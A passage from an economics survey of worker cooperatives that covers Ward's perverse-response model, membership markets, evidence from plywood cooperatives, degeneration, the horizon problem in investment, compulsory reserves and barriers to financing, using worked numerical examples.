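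Suppose a firm with *L* workers produces *Q* = 100√*L* units an hour, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. The fixed cost is €1,000 an hour, and workers can earn €10 an hour elsewhere. The table shows the best size for each type of firm at two prices.

| Price | Cooperative: members | Cooperative: output | Income per member | Conventional firm: workers | Conventional firm: output | Wage |
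|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | 100 | 1,000 | €10.00 | 100 | 1,000 | €10.00 |
| €2.50 | 64 | 800 | €15.63 | 156 | 1,250 | €10.00 |

When the price rises by a quarter, the conventional firm wants 56 more workers and the cooperative wants 36 fewer.

Adding a member spreads the fixed cost over more people but lowers average revenue per member. At a price of €2, income per member is highest with 100 members. At €2.50, revenue is higher and the fixed cost is unchanged, so income per member is highest in a smaller firm. With 100 members, each would earn €15 an hour, but the last one adds only about €12.50 to revenue. If that person left, the other 99 would share the difference and each earn about 2.5 cents an hour more. Further departures would keep raising the remaining members' income until 64 were left.

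A higher fixed cost increases the cooperative's ideal size, another odd result, which Putterman (2006) points out in *Labor-Managed Firms*. If the fixed cost in the example rose to €1,250 while the price stayed at €2.50, the ideal size would go back up to 100 members. The conventional firm's ideal size would still be 156 workers.

Such cooperatives would also leave workers in jobs where they produce less than they could. Someone who earns €10 an hour elsewhere could add more than €15 an hour to the 64-member cooperative's revenue, but the members gain nothing by admitting that person on equal terms.

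### Why members wouldn't vote to shrink

In Ward's model, members ignore what happens to the people who leave. Real members have to vote on the cut, and any of them might be among the 36 who go. If everyone faces the same risk, a member has a 64 percent chance of earning €15.63 and a 36 percent chance of falling back to €10. On average that is €13.60, less than the €15 each would earn if everyone stayed. Burdín credits this objection to a 1989 article by Moene.

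Members could also compensate the people who lose their jobs. In *Optimal Membership, Employment, and Income Distribution in Unionized and Labor-Managed Firms*, Spinnewyn and Svejnar (1990) showed that a firm whose members share the risk of layoffs this way doesn't respond perversely, though its behavior depends heavily on how many members it starts with. In the example, compensating 36 people for the €5 an hour they each lose would cost €180 an hour, but the 64 who stay would gain only €40 between them.

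Putterman lists several other replies. When a product's price rises, a cooperative can make more of it without admitting new members by lengthening its working hours, buying more materials or moving people from other products. Members may care about jobs as well as income, as those of some Italian cooperatives seem to. In the long run, high incomes should attract new firms to the industry, so output would rise even if no existing cooperative grew. But this last reply depends on people founding new cooperatives, which they rarely do.

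Most of these replies explain why a cooperative wouldn't shrink, but not why it would admit new members. If 100 members earn €15 each, one more would add about €12.50 and take nearly €15. Members who care only about their own income would therefore neither expel nor admit anyone, and the firm might still shrink slowly if it didn't replace people who retired. This prediction is more believable than Ward's.

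### Selling memberships

Members would have a reason to grow the firm if newcomers paid to join. Suppose the 100 members in the example admit 56 more. Everyone then earns €13.60 an hour, which is less than the original members earned before but €3.60 more than the newcomers could earn elsewhere. If each newcomer pays that €3.60 for membership, the original members each receive about €2 an hour more, for a total of roughly €15.60. They therefore gain by growing to the same size as the conventional firm.

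Dow (2025), in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me*, writes that the older models gave labor-managed firms "unnecessary flaws" by leaving out a market for memberships. In theory, if markets are complete and competitive, selling memberships makes cooperatives and conventional firms behave identically. Dow also explains why cooperatives can charge for a job when conventional firms usually can't. An employer who sold jobs could dismiss the buyers and sell the same jobs again, but workers who control the firm have no such reason to dismiss each other.

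Markets in memberships are nevertheless rare, partly because memberships would be expensive. In the example, €3.60 an hour comes to about €6,100 over a working year of 1,700 hours. Someone who expected to stay ten years would have to pay around €61,000 up front, less a discount for paying early. Buyers also can't easily tell how good the firm's prospects are. Dow argues that if many ventures are bad and workers can't tell which, they won't pay much to join even the good ones.

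Memberships are also harder to trade than investors' shares, because one worker must replace another each time a membership changes hands. The remaining members may end up with a poor colleague, and Burdín attributes this explanation for the rarity of membership markets to Dow and Putterman (2000), in *Why capital suppliers (usually) hire workers*. Members can insist on approving each buyer, but that leaves fewer buyers. Skillman and Dow (2005), in *Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms*, add that workers find it much harder to move between firms than investors do, so the market for any one cooperative's memberships is small to begin with.

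An open market in memberships would give members the best reason to expand the firm, but it also makes it easier for them to sell out to investors, which can end the cooperative. Skillman and Dow note that long-lasting cooperatives, including the Mondragon group, often avoid such a market.

### How plywood cooperatives responded to prices

The plywood cooperatives of the US Pacific Northwest are a good test of these theories because they sold memberships, hired some non-members and competed with conventional mills at prices that no single mill could influence.

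The first plywood cooperative was Olympia Veneer, founded in 1921. According to APA's *Plywood in Retrospect*, each shareholder had to contribute two sums of $500 and could pay at least the second by working at the mill. Only 90 to 100 shareholders worked there at the start, because most of the others didn't want to leave fairly good jobs for such an uncertain venture. By the 1950s the Pacific Northwest made nearly all American softwood plywood, and cooperatives made between a fifth and a quarter of it, according to Pencavel's *Worker Cooperatives* (2018). There were 18 plywood cooperatives in 1974. But the region's old forests were running out and logs were becoming more expensive, so the industry moved south. The Northwest's share of national production fell from 99 percent in 1960 to 23 percent in 1992, and many mills closed, both cooperative and conventional.

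A member usually owned one share, which came with a vote and priority over non-members for work. Members could sell their shares, but the board had to approve the sale, and a buyer from outside usually had to work at the mill for a trial period first. In the 1980s, sellers were asking more than $80,000 for a share in several of the most profitable mills.

Even these prices seem to have been too low. In *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, Craig and Pencavel (1992) found from share prices that membership had been "extremely profitable". At three cooperatives, someone who bought a share and worked there would have been much better off than someone who worked in a conventional mill. They thought the most likely explanation was that cooperatives had trouble raising capital. The cooperatives also tried to keep shares affordable for working households.

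Existing members have less incentive to expand the firm when newcomers pay less for membership. In the example, if newcomers paid less than about €2.50 an hour instead of the full €3.60, the original members would be better off keeping the firm at 100 members than expanding it to 156.

The same study tested Ward's prediction directly, using 200 observations of 41 mills in Washington state between 1968 and 1986. It measured how each mill departed from its own average when the price of plywood changed, after accounting for the price of logs. The table shows Craig and Pencavel's estimates for a 10 percent rise in the plywood price.

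| Outcome | Cooperatives | Union mills | Non-union mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +9.1% | +18.2% | +15.1% |
| Employment | +0.3% | +7.0% | +6.1% |
| Yearly hours per worker | −0.1% | +3.7% | +7.3% |
| Hourly pay | +9.4% | +1.9% | −0.2% |

The increases in output and pay at the cooperatives are statistically significant, as are the increases in output, employment and hours at the union mills. None of the estimates for the nine non-union mills is statistically significant.

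Cooperatives increased output when the price rose, but only half as much as union mills did. Ward's model predicts that they would reduce output. In the worked example, a 10 percent price rise would cut the cooperative's ideal membership by 17 percent and its output by 9 percent.

Pencavel's later estimates are less favorable to cooperatives. They come from a smaller set of 173 observations, in which a 10 percent price rise went with only 2 percent more output in cooperatives, compared with about 9 percent in conventional mills. The cooperatives' figure is compatible with anything from a 2.5 percent fall to a 6.4 percent rise, so it doesn't rule out a small perverse response. But in the same estimates the cooperatives used 10 percent more logs, which is hard to reconcile with so little extra plywood, so the output figure may be too low. In both sets of estimates, employment in cooperatives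 hardly changed and pay rose almost in line with the price.

Pencavel suggests thinking of the number of members as a long-run choice, like the number of machines a firm owns. A cooperative keeps that number fixed, so members' incomes rise and fall with business. This fits the prediction that members neither expel nor admit people when business improves.

Evidence from other countries doesn't support the perverse response either. Putterman reports that Chinese collective farms produced more when the government raised prices. Some observers thought Yugoslav firms were reluctant to take on workers, as Ward's model predicts, but there is no evidence that this reluctance stopped them from producing more of a product when its price rose.

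These estimates measure responses to prices in the same year, so they don't show whether members keep a firm small over decades. Mill size gives some indication. On average, plywood cooperatives had about as many workers as unionized mills and roughly three times as many as non-union mills, so they weren't small for their industry.

### How hiring can turn a cooperative into a conventional firm

Members who don't want to share the surplus can hire employees at the market wage. Hired workers may then gradually replace members until the cooperative is a conventional firm, a process economists call degeneration. Ben-Ner's *On the stability of the cooperative type of organization* (1984) analyzes how cooperatives replace "expensive" members with "inexpensive" wage laborers.

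In the worked example at a price of €2.50, the 100 members can hire 56 employees at €10 an hour. Nearly all of these employees bring in more than they cost, so each member's income rises from €15 to €15.63. When a member retires, the others can replace them with a new member at €15.63 or an employee at €10. If they always choose the employee, the workforce stays at 156 while fewer and fewer members share the surplus.

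| Members | Hired employees | Income per member (an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0 | €13.60 |
| 100 | 56 | €15.63 |
| 64 | 92 | €18.79 |
| 10 | 146 | €66.25 |
| 1 | 155 | €572.50 |

If members keep being replaced with employees, the last member left owns a conventional firm. The temptation to replace them is weak at first but becomes much stronger as their number falls. Replacing one of 100 members gives each of the others about 6 cents an hour more, which many people would give up to keep the firm as it is, while replacing one of ten gives each of the others €6.25.

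Ben-Ner showed that this can happen even when a cooperative's workers are more productive than those of a similar conventional firm. In the example with 100 members, a member would have to produce €5.63 an hour more than an employee to be worth the extra cost. He concluded that cooperatives are best able to remain cooperatives in marginal industries, where members earn more than they could elsewhere because cooperation makes them more productive.

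Ben-Ner also found that a competitive market in memberships isn't generally enough to prevent degeneration. If memberships are too cheap, as they seem to have been in the plywood cooperatives, such a market may even encourage degeneration, because the firm can buy a departing member's share for less than it is worth and hire an employee instead.

### How often cooperatives degenerate

Olympia Veneer came to rely more on hired workers as it bought the shares of departing members. By the time it was sold to a conventional company in 1954, only a few of its workers were shareholders. Craig and Pencavel saw signs that other plywood cooperatives had also come to rely more on hired workers since the late 1950s, but they weren't confident of this because their membership data were irregular.

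Hired workers remained a minority in most of the mills, and many had not been excluded from membership. Some were serving a trial period for membership or saving for a share. Others, such as electricians and maintenance workers, did different jobs from the members. A growing number of hired workers is therefore weak evidence of degeneration unless we know whether they could have joined.

Large cooperatives can add non-members without replacing anyone. According to GEO's summary of a study by Kasmir, Fagor Electrodomésticos, an appliance maker in the Mondragon group, had 1,900 members and 200 workers on short-term contracts in the Basque Country, plus more employees in foreign subsidiaries. These groups fared very differently after Fagor went bankrupt in 2013. In Israel, non-members eventually made up more than half of the cooperatives' workforce.

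Still, Putterman reports that studies of how cooperatives begin and end have found few that followed Ben-Ner's path exactly. Some members sell their firm to investors and become employees, but this takes a single decision rather than years of replacing members.

The strongest evidence against degeneration comes from France, which has had worker cooperatives continuously since the mid-nineteenth century. Fakhfakh and colleagues say these firms have not degenerated. They attribute this to the rule that non-members must also get part of the profit.

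That rule can't remove the temptation by itself, because it covers only a quarter of the profit. If the ten members in the table had to share that quarter with all 156 workers but could divide the rest among themselves, they would still earn about €53 an hour each. How French cooperatives divide their profit matters more. In 2025 at most 12 percent of it could go to shareholders alone, because the rest went to employees or into reserves. With that split, if a cooperative replaced one of its 100 members, each of the others would gain less than 1 cent an hour instead of 6 cents. Members could still vote themselves higher wages than they pay new employees, but they would gain very little profit by excluding anyone.

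Most employees who stay in French cooperatives become members. Among those with at least two years in the firm, the share who were members rose to 91 percent in 2007, then fell to 87 percent in 2008. The profit rule and the legal obstacles to converting or selling a cooperative probably both help, but it isn't clear how much each contributes.

Uruguay's figures are even harder to interpret because the law there limits hiring, so a low proportion of hired workers doesn't show what members would choose without the limit.

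## Do members invest too little in their firm?

Members of a worker cooperative decide how much of its surplus to invest. In theory, they will invest too little because they may not get the money back when they leave. There is little sign of such underinvestment in France and Italy. Both countries make cooperatives keep part of their profit, but many keep far more than the law requires, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

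### What leaving costs a member

Suppose a cooperative with ten members can buy a workshop for €100,000 that would add €10,000 a year to its surplus indefinitely. Each member would give up €10,000 in labor dividends now and then get an extra €1,000 a year. An investor who could earn 5 percent elsewhere would buy the workshop, since it returns 10 percent. But a member who leaves after ten years collects ten payments of €1,000 and never gets the €10,000 back. At 5 percent interest, those payments are worth about €7,700 today, so this member would do better to take the dividend and save it.

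Economists call this the horizon problem. Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich described it in 1970, and Jaroslav Vanek developed his own version in 1977. Burdín notes that the criticism was originally about Yugoslavia's state-owned firms.

The yearly return that a member needs is:

*r* = *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)⁻ᵀ)

Here *i* is the interest rate on the member's savings and *T* is the number of years until the member leaves. Each year's return has to cover the lost interest and pay back part of the original sum. The fewer years the member has left, the larger that part must be. The table shows the result when savings earn 5 percent.

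| Who puts in the money | Return needed each year | Per €10,000 invested |
|---|---|---|
| Member leaving in 5 years | 23% | €2,310 |
| Member leaving in 10 years | 13% | €1,295 |
| Member leaving in 20 years | 8% | €802 |
| Owner who can sell at any time | 5% | €500 |

The workshop's 10 percent return is enough only for members who expect to stay for a little over 14 years or longer. If most members expect to leave sooner, they will vote against the workshop, even though it is worth twice what it costs.

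The problem arises only when an investment outlasts a member's stay. If €10,000 buys a machine that wears out completely in five years, an investor also needs €2,310 a year to recover the money with interest. So if the problem is real, cooperatives will have too few buildings, but not necessarily too few computers. The problem also disappears if a lender provides the whole €100,000 at 5 percent and doesn't require repayment while the workshop lasts. Members would then pay €5,000 a year in interest and gain €10,000 a year, so even a member about to leave would benefit.

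Vanek goes further, arguing that if members pay nothing to use collectively owned equipment, each departure leaves more of it for those who stay, so they have no reason to replace anyone. If small firms are as efficient as large ones, a cooperative would then shrink until it had one member. Pérotin notes in *The Performance of Workers’ Cooperatives* that critics have questioned several of these models' assumptions, including those about how long equipment lasts.

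### Which ownership rules remove the problem

The horizon problem depends on what members can take with them when they leave. The next table compares four ownership rules for a member who invests €10,000 and leaves after ten years. It assumes that savings earn 5 percent and that the investment pays a steady return every year.

| Where the money goes | What the member gets back | Return needed each year | Main drawback |
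|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible reserve | Nothing | 13% | Members have little reason to contribute voluntarily |
| Share repaid at face value | €10,000 | 5% | No protection against inflation |
| Individual capital account | The balance of the account | 5% | The firm must find the cash |
| Tradable share | Whatever a buyer will pay | 5% | Newcomers may be unable to afford it, and members may sell to investors |

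Cooperatives often combine these rules. In the Italian example from the first section, the firm kept €25,000 of its profit, with €10,000 in members' accounts and €15,000 in the indivisible reserve. If members had been free to take all of it home, a member planning to leave in ten years would have needed a return of about 10 percent to keep the money in the firm.

Face-value shares and capital accounts work less well for investments that pay off late. Suppose a new product will earn nothing for ten years and a great deal after that. A member who leaves in year ten gets the original €10,000 back, perhaps with interest, but none of the later profit. The member could benefit from that profit only by selling a tradable share.

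Individual accounts can also leave the firm short of cash. If a cooperative has 100 members with €40,000 each in their accounts and four leave every year, it must pay out €160,000 a year. If 30 founders of similar age retire in the same year, it must pay out €1.2 million. Paying them over five years would reduce this to €240,000 a year, and Pérotin recommends installments for this reason. The retired members then have to wait for their money, which stays in a firm where they no longer have a vote.

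Another solution is to pay out part of each account while the member still works at the firm. *Dividends, Labor Remuneration, and Worker Shares in Worker Cooperatives* (2024) describes a Slovenian proposal to do this on a fixed schedule, with newer members' retained profit gradually replacing older members' money. This would also reduce the savings a member stands to lose if the firm fails.

Members with tradable shares can recover their investment from the buyer when they sell, but a high share price that rewards them for investing also gives them a reason to sell the whole firm. Pérotin reports that workers bought several British bus companies during the privatizations of the 1990s. Such companies commonly ended up with a conventional owner within a few years, especially if they did well.

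### How much is a departing member's stake worth?

A firm's usual "fair market value" has two parts. Net asset value is what the firm owns minus what it owes. Goodwill is the present value of its expected future profit, after paying for labor and a normal return on capital. In *Why 'Fair Market Valuations' are Inappropriate for Employee-Owned Firms and Partnerships*, Ellerman (2025) argues that departing members should receive a share of net asset value only.

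If a cooperative has ten members, net assets of €400,000 and an expected profit of €40,000 a year, its goodwill at 5 percent interest is worth €800,000. Each member's stake is therefore worth €40,000 by net asset value and €120,000 by market value.

In a conventional firm, future workers can claim only their wages, so the current shareholders can sell the right to future profits. In a cooperative, future profits will belong to the people working there when the firm earns them. Ellerman compares membership to a vote in a town's elections. People have the vote because they live in the town, and they can't sell it when they move away. A successor who paid the extra €80,000 would lose €4,000 a year in interest, which is exactly a tenth of the yearly profit, so the members who left would have taken all the gains from the cooperative's future success.

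This is a good argument about who has a right to future profits, but it doesn't address the horizon problem, which concerns members' incentive to create those profits. If members spend €100,000 on training or on the firm's reputation, the accounts normally record a cost and no new asset. Net asset value falls by €10,000 per member, so someone about to retire bears part of the cost and gets none of the benefit. *Dividends, Labor Remuneration, and Worker Shares in Worker Cooperatives* makes a similar criticism of accounts that record only past profits.

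Valuing stakes at net asset value also gives members more reason to sell the firm. If the ten members could sell it to an investor for its full market value, each would get €80,000 more than their account holds. Ellerman acknowledges that members of a profitable firm would always gain by selling it, so his rule needs some legal obstacle to selling.

US law requires privately held companies with an ESOP to get a market valuation every year and to buy back departing employees' shares at that price. Ellerman thinks this is one reason some of these companies are eventually sold, but he gives no figures. For Slovenia, which passed its own ESOP law in October 2025, he recommends that accounts record sums of money rather than numbers of shares, so that the firm can divide each year's change in net assets according to members' work.

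### Replacing wages with dividends

In *Dividend-Based Labor Remuneration and Tradable Shares in Worker Cooperatives* (*Risks*, 2025), Tortia proposes a market in cooperative shares. Instead of a fixed wage, members would receive dividends from what remains after the firm has paid its other costs. Outside investors could also buy dividend-paying shares. The article's 2024 draft presents this as a thought experiment that no cooperative is known to have tried.

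Tortia's plan aims to reduce the conflict between members and investors. When members earn wages, they can vote themselves a raise at the investors' expense. Under the plan, both groups would depend on the same pool of money, and the share price would reward members for investments that pay off after they leave. A follow-up paper, *The economics and finance of dividend-based labor remuneration and tradable shares* (Tortia, 2025), proposes making the shares non-voting to preserve the rule of one vote per member.

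This solves the horizon problem only if shares sell at a sensible price. The 2024 draft accepts that when employees own nearly all the shares, buyers are few and have little money, so prices can be badly distorted. Outside investors would enlarge the market, but they would have to trust members not to change how the pool is divided. They would also receive part of any extra surplus, which would weaken members' incentive to work. Without a fixed wage, members would bear even more of the firm's risk. Tortia expects flexible pay to make jobs more secure, as it seems to in existing cooperatives, but most of those cooperatives also pay wages.

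### Why a compulsory reserve can increase investment

Vanek himself suggested a compulsory reserve of the kind France and Italy have, and the Mondragon group has adopted one through its own rules.

An indivisible reserve causes the horizon problem when members can choose whether to contribute, but a compulsory one can solve it. Suppose the law has required the cooperative to put €10,000 per member into the reserve. The cooperative can leave the money in a bank at 5 percent or buy equipment that returns 7 percent. A member who will leave in ten years won't get the €10,000 back either way, so they vote for the equipment, which brings in €700 a year instead of €500. If they could have taken the €10,000 home, they would have wanted a return of at least 13 percent before investing it.

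The rule can also lead members to invest too much. If the cooperative's best project returns 3 percent and the bank pays 2 percent, members gain by choosing the project. Investors who could earn 5 percent elsewhere would want the money back, but the cooperative can't pay it out. Pérotin also cites the Italian researcher Alberto Zevi, who worries that members who inherit large reserves may become complacent and expect the money to earn income for them. Mondragon's cooperatives charge new members a nonrefundable fee toward the collective capital, which may make them more committed.

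Members can partly avoid the rule, because it applies to profit and they decide how much of the surplus to pay out as wages. Pérotin cites a study by Legacoop's research center of large and medium-sized Italian cooperatives. In manufacturing and construction, profit in 2007 would have been 13 percent higher without the pay increases that members approved after learning the year's surplus. In social cooperatives, which provide welfare services or employ disadvantaged people, profit would have been 50 percent higher.

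A locked reserve also stops members from closing or selling the firm to get at its capital. Many British building societies, which belonged to their customers, gave up mutual ownership once the law let them. Members of some of Britain's older worker cooperatives could divide the collective assets if the firm dissolved, and some observers believed that they closed firms for this reason. But Pérotin thinks the shortage of new ones did at least as much to reduce the number of cooperatives.

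### Do cooperatives actually invest less?

If the theory is right, cooperatives that own more of their capital collectively should invest less. Estrin and Jones tested this on 270 French worker cooperatives from 1970 to 1979. According to Pérotin, the share of collective capital in a firm's assets had no effect on its investment. In *The Determinants of Investment in Employee Owned Firms* (1998), Estrin and Jones conclude that most of the obstacles theorists had stressed played no role in practice.

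That research compared cooperatives only with each other, but Pérotin also describes a 2008 study by Gago and colleagues that included conventional firms. It used about 1,900 yearly observations of cooperatives and 190,000 of conventional firms in French manufacturing between 1989 and 2004. In the preliminary results, cooperatives invested no less than similar conventional firms. This is consistent with the growth in fixed assets that Fakhfakh and colleagues found. None of these studies shows how much French members would invest without a compulsory reserve.

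Italian cooperatives often keep more of their profit in the firm than the law requires. Pérotin reports that Navarra studied 60 worker cooperatives in the province of Ravenna from 2000 to 2005 and found that they consistently kept a much larger share than the legal minimum. Tax concessions explain part of this.

Job security may explain more of members' willingness to build up a reserve they cannot take with them. Navarra (2016) argues that members use the locked reserve to keep both jobs and wages steady in a downturn. In an earlier example, a 10 percent fall in demand left a firm with ten workers €30,000 short of its usual wage bill. A reserve of that size would let the firm pay everyone in full for a year. Members still lose their share of the reserve when they leave, but it has protected their income while they worked there. The theory that members underinvest leaves out this benefit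 because it includes only the return on the investment.

A cooperative can retain a lot of profit without investing much of it. To protect wages, it has to keep some of the money in a form it can spend quickly, which leaves less for machinery.

Members' feelings about the firm also seem to matter. *Profit Reinvestment in Italian Worker Cooperatives* (Navarra, 2011) found that workers with a longer time horizon cared more about reinvesting profit, as the theory predicts. A feeling of belonging to the firm also had a strong positive effect on willingness to put money into locked assets, but only among members. This effect seemed stronger when workers were more involved in decisions. These findings are about attitudes, and people who already support reinvestment may feel a stronger sense of belonging.

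Some researchers doubt that Italian cooperatives have enough capital. Tortia (2005), in *The accumulation of Capital in Labour-Managed Firms*, attributes undercapitalization to indivisible reserves and proposes reserves that members could eventually withdraw. *Finance, Property Rights and Productivity in Italian Cooperatives* (George, Fontanari and Tortia, 2020) points out that too little capital should also lower output per worker.

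Some older evidence supports individual stakes, though for a different reason. Estrin, Jones and Svejnar found a link between individual share ownership and productivity, but members may have put more money into cooperatives that were already doing well. A 1995 study by Estrin and Jones allowed for this and still found that larger stakes raised productivity in French cooperatives. The negative effect of collective capital is less certain, because it appeared only in Italy and, as Pérotin notes, depended on how the researchers set up their equation.

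Members could also invest little because they are impatient or dislike risk. A 2018 experiment with real money compared 96 managers of Uruguayan worker cooperatives, most of which choose their managers from among the members, with 100 managers of conventional firms. When choosing between a payment now and a larger one in three months, the two groups were about equally impatient. They also chose between safe payments and a gamble. Cooperative managers were about 10 percentage points less likely to prefer the gamble to a safe sum above its average payout, but the groups' average attitudes to risk did not differ significantly.

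Cooperatives whose members are reluctant to gamble could avoid risky projects. But the experiment is a poor test of the horizon problem, which affects even very patient members because they lose their capital when they leave.

### Reluctance or a shortage of money?

A cooperative may have little equipment per worker because its members don't want to invest or because it couldn't raise the money. Either way, it would pass up profitable projects. Fakhfakh and colleagues explain that capital growth can help distinguish the two causes. If members are reluctant to invest, the firm's capital should grow slowly. If the firm is short of money, it should start with little equipment but add to it at least as fast as other firms do.

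In France, capital per worker grew faster in cooperatives in only two of the eleven industry comparisons, where the evidence was weak, and there was no significant difference in the other nine. Fakhfakh and colleagues conclude that this doesn't fit with members being reluctant to invest, or really with cooperatives being short of money. But the compulsory reserve could hide members' reluctance by making capital grow anyway, and most of the data exclude cooperatives with fewer than 20 employees, which are probably the ones most short of money.

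Evidence from elsewhere is inconclusive. The lower investment reported in Uruguay could have either cause, and the fall in assets per worker after Italian buyouts could be due to chance.

Estrin and Jones found that French cooperatives invested more when outsiders funded a larger share, which suggests that some were short of money. However, a cooperative with a large project is more likely to need a loan, so the higher investment may have caused the borrowing. Gago and colleagues found that French cooperatives were no shorter of money than conventional firms, but they studied a later period.

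The problem may also change as a cooperative gets older. In *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms* (1992), Estrin and Jones found that many French cooperatives were still healthy after 50 years, but their financial structure became less efficient with age. They argue that these firms may accumulate too much collective capital. A cooperative that lacked money for good projects when it was new may therefore later have more than it can use well, with no right to pay it out.

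## How do worker-owned firms raise money, and what stops them?

People who fund a business usually want either control or security, and a new worker cooperative can offer little of either. The problem is worst for start-ups that need expensive equipment. It is smaller when workers take over a company that already makes money, because they can buy it with its future earnings, as American employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) do.

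### Six sources of money

| Source | Who loses if the firm fails | Control it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Member stakes | Each member, up to the size of the stake | One vote each, whatever the stake |
| Retained profit | The members, who could have taken it as pay | None to outsiders |
| Bank loans | The bank, after the members have lost their capital, and anyone who guaranteed the loan | No votes, but the bank can set conditions and seize collateral |
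| Outside shares | The investors, alongside the members | No votes, or a limited share of them |
| Cooperative loan funds | The fund and the people who put money into it | Usually no votes |
| Public funds | Taxpayers | From none to a minority of votes |

Members keep full control when they fund the firm with their own money, but they rarely have much. The median price of a worker's share in the United States is $875. Retained profit can bring in far more, as it does in France and Italy, but the firm has to make a profit first. If ten members together leave $100,000 in the firm each year, they need six years to build up $600,000.

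A bank loan also leaves the votes with the members. But the firm owes the same payment in good years and bad, so borrowing makes members' incomes less stable.

Investors who buy shares get no fixed payment, so they take on more risk than a bank does and usually expect votes in return. A cooperative can sell them non-voting shares or limit their votes. Italy's limit of one-third of the votes for outside investors also applies to board seats, according to *Istruttoria legislativa sul progetto di legge in materia di partecipazione dei lavoratori* (2025) by Cooperazione Finanza Impresa (CFI), a state-backed fund that invests in cooperatives.

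### Finding $60,000 per member

Suppose ten people want to start a manufacturing cooperative that needs equipment costing $200,000 per worker, or $2 million in total. A bank will lend 70 percent of this, which is $1.4 million. The members have to find the other $600,000, or $60,000 each. Someone who can save $5,000 a year would need 12 years to raise their share.

American manufacturers had an average of close to $200,000 of equipment per worker in 2011. The retail average is about $80,000, so if a bank lent 70 percent of the cost, each member of a retail cooperative would need to put in $24,000. If members put in only the median share price of $875 and the bank still lent 70 percent, the cooperative could buy about $2,900 of equipment per worker.

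The bank won't lend the full $2 million because it might not be repaid. If the firm fails and the used machines sell for 70 percent of their original price, the sale would cover the bank's $1.4 million loan but would fall $600,000 short of covering a $2 million one. Specialized machines may sell for much less. If they sell for only 40 percent of their original price and the bank lends no more than that, each member has to put in $120,000. Spending on training or advertising leaves the bank nothing to sell if the firm fails.

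The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued in the 1990s that borrowers with little of their own money at stake have a reason to gamble. If a risky plan succeeds, they keep the gains, and if it fails, the bank bears most of the loss. Offering the bank a higher interest rate doesn't solve this problem, so banks want owners to risk some of their own money. People without savings can't do that, however good their plan is.

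A conventional firm with ten workers needs the same $600,000, but it can raise it from one wealthy founder or a few investors, who receive the votes in exchange. The cooperative has to raise it from its ten workers or from outsiders who accept little or no control.

A worker cooperative whose members can't afford to buy equipment may be able to rent it. If the cooperative stops paying for a van, the leasing company can take it back and rent it to someone else, so it doesn't need the members to be rich. It will be more cautious about a machine built for one factory, because nobody else may want it.

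A bank may also accept personal guarantees, which let it collect the debt from members' own property if the firm can't pay. This helps only if members have property. It can also leave one person with far more risk than control, because a member who guarantees the whole $1.4 million still has only one vote in ten.

### Savings and job in the same firm

Workers who have $60,000 may still not want to invest it where they work, because if the cooperative fails, they lose both their savings and their wages. An outside investor who spreads $60,000 evenly over 60 firms loses $1,000 when one of them fails, and keeps their job.

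Suppose a member has $60,000 in one cooperative, an investor has $60,000 spread evenly across many firms, and every firm has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. Both have an expected loss of $3,000 a year. The investor will lose roughly that amount in a typical year, while the member will usually lose nothing but has a one-in-twenty chance of losing all $60,000. Most people would want a higher return for taking the member's risk. Bowles and Gintis add that people with little wealth tend to be less willing to take risks, so a cooperative might turn down a promising but uncertain project even if it could raise the money.

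### Why outside investors worry about members' pay

Suppose outsiders pay the $600,000 and receive non-voting shares that entitle them to 30 percent of the profit. In a year with a profit of $200,000, they get $60,000, a return of 10 percent. The ten members share the other $140,000, or $14,000 each. But the members could vote themselves a raise of $20,000 each. The profit would then be zero, the investors would get nothing, and each member would be $6,000 better off.

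Investors will pay little for shares in a worker-owned firm if they expect its members to raise their own pay at the expense of profits. The members could promise to hold down their pay, but they control the firm and might later change their minds. In *Governing the Firm* (2003), Gregory Dow treats the difficulty of making such promises believable as an important reason why workers rarely control firms.

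Outside investors have some reason to worry that members will raise their own pay at investors' expense, since Italian cooperatives do raise members' pay after they learn the year's surplus. A contract could tie pay to union wages, or give investors a fixed return before members get any raise, but a fixed return moves risk back to the members, much as a loan does. Voting rights protect investors only if they have enough votes to block a decision. Italy limits investors to one-third of the votes, so they can't stop a pay rise that all the members support and that needs only a simple majority.

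### Government-backed loans in the United States

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees part of each bank loan made to a small firm under its 7(a) program, so it covers part of the bank's loss if the firm defaults. Standard loans can be as large as $5 million. Under SBA's *Lender and Development Company Loan Programs* (2026), the rulebook in force since October 1, 2026, lenders must rely mainly on a firm's cash flow for repayment, not on its collateral.

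Loans backed by the US Small Business Administration (SBA) should suit cooperatives with steady income and few assets, but the personal guarantee is an obstacle. NCBA CLUSA's *Leveling the Playing Field* (2024), a campaign paper from an American cooperative association, explains that the SBA requires a guarantee from anyone who owns at least 20 percent of the business. In a cooperative with six or more equal members, nobody owns that much. The SBA then looks to the "majority owners", but a cooperative whose members have equal votes has none. Cooperatives are therefore formally eligible but, according to the association, can't get the loans.

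In 2018 Congress told the SBA to look for alternatives to the guarantee, but in 2023 the agency confirmed that it would require one from cooperatives unless a law prohibited it. O'Brien (2026), in *Change of Ownership Transactions Under SOP 50 10 8.1*, summarizes the current rules for buying a company and mentions no waiver for cooperatives. She reports that an owner who sells to a cooperative or an ESOP and keeps a stake must guarantee the whole loan without limit. This discourages owners from selling gradually, or from staying on as members to help the new firm through its first years.

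The new rules also restrict who can own the borrowing firm. All direct and indirect owners must now be US citizens or nationals whose main home is in the country or its territories, according to Coleman (2026), in *New SOP 5010 8.1 Impacts Biz-Aq Loans, Small Loans*. Green card holders also qualified until the end of September 2026, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026). If the SBA applies the rule to every member, it will exclude cooperatives far more often than firms with one owner. For example, if one worker in 20 had a green card and cooperatives drew their members at random, about 40 percent of cooperatives with ten members would include at least one green card holder, as would 92 percent of those with fifty.

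The US agriculture department also guarantees business loans. Its rule, *Personal, partnership, and corporate guarantees*, has the same 20 percent threshold but generally lets owners guarantee only their own share of the debt. An owner with a quarter of the firm would guarantee a quarter of the loan. This matches risk to ownership much better than an unlimited guarantee.

### Do lenders turn good cooperatives away?

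Credit rationing occurs when lenders refuse firms that would probably repay, even if those firms offer to pay more interest. The best test of whether cooperatives face it would compare their loan applications with those of conventional firms with similar finances. Most research on cooperatives instead uses investment or survival as indirect evidence of whether firms lack credit.

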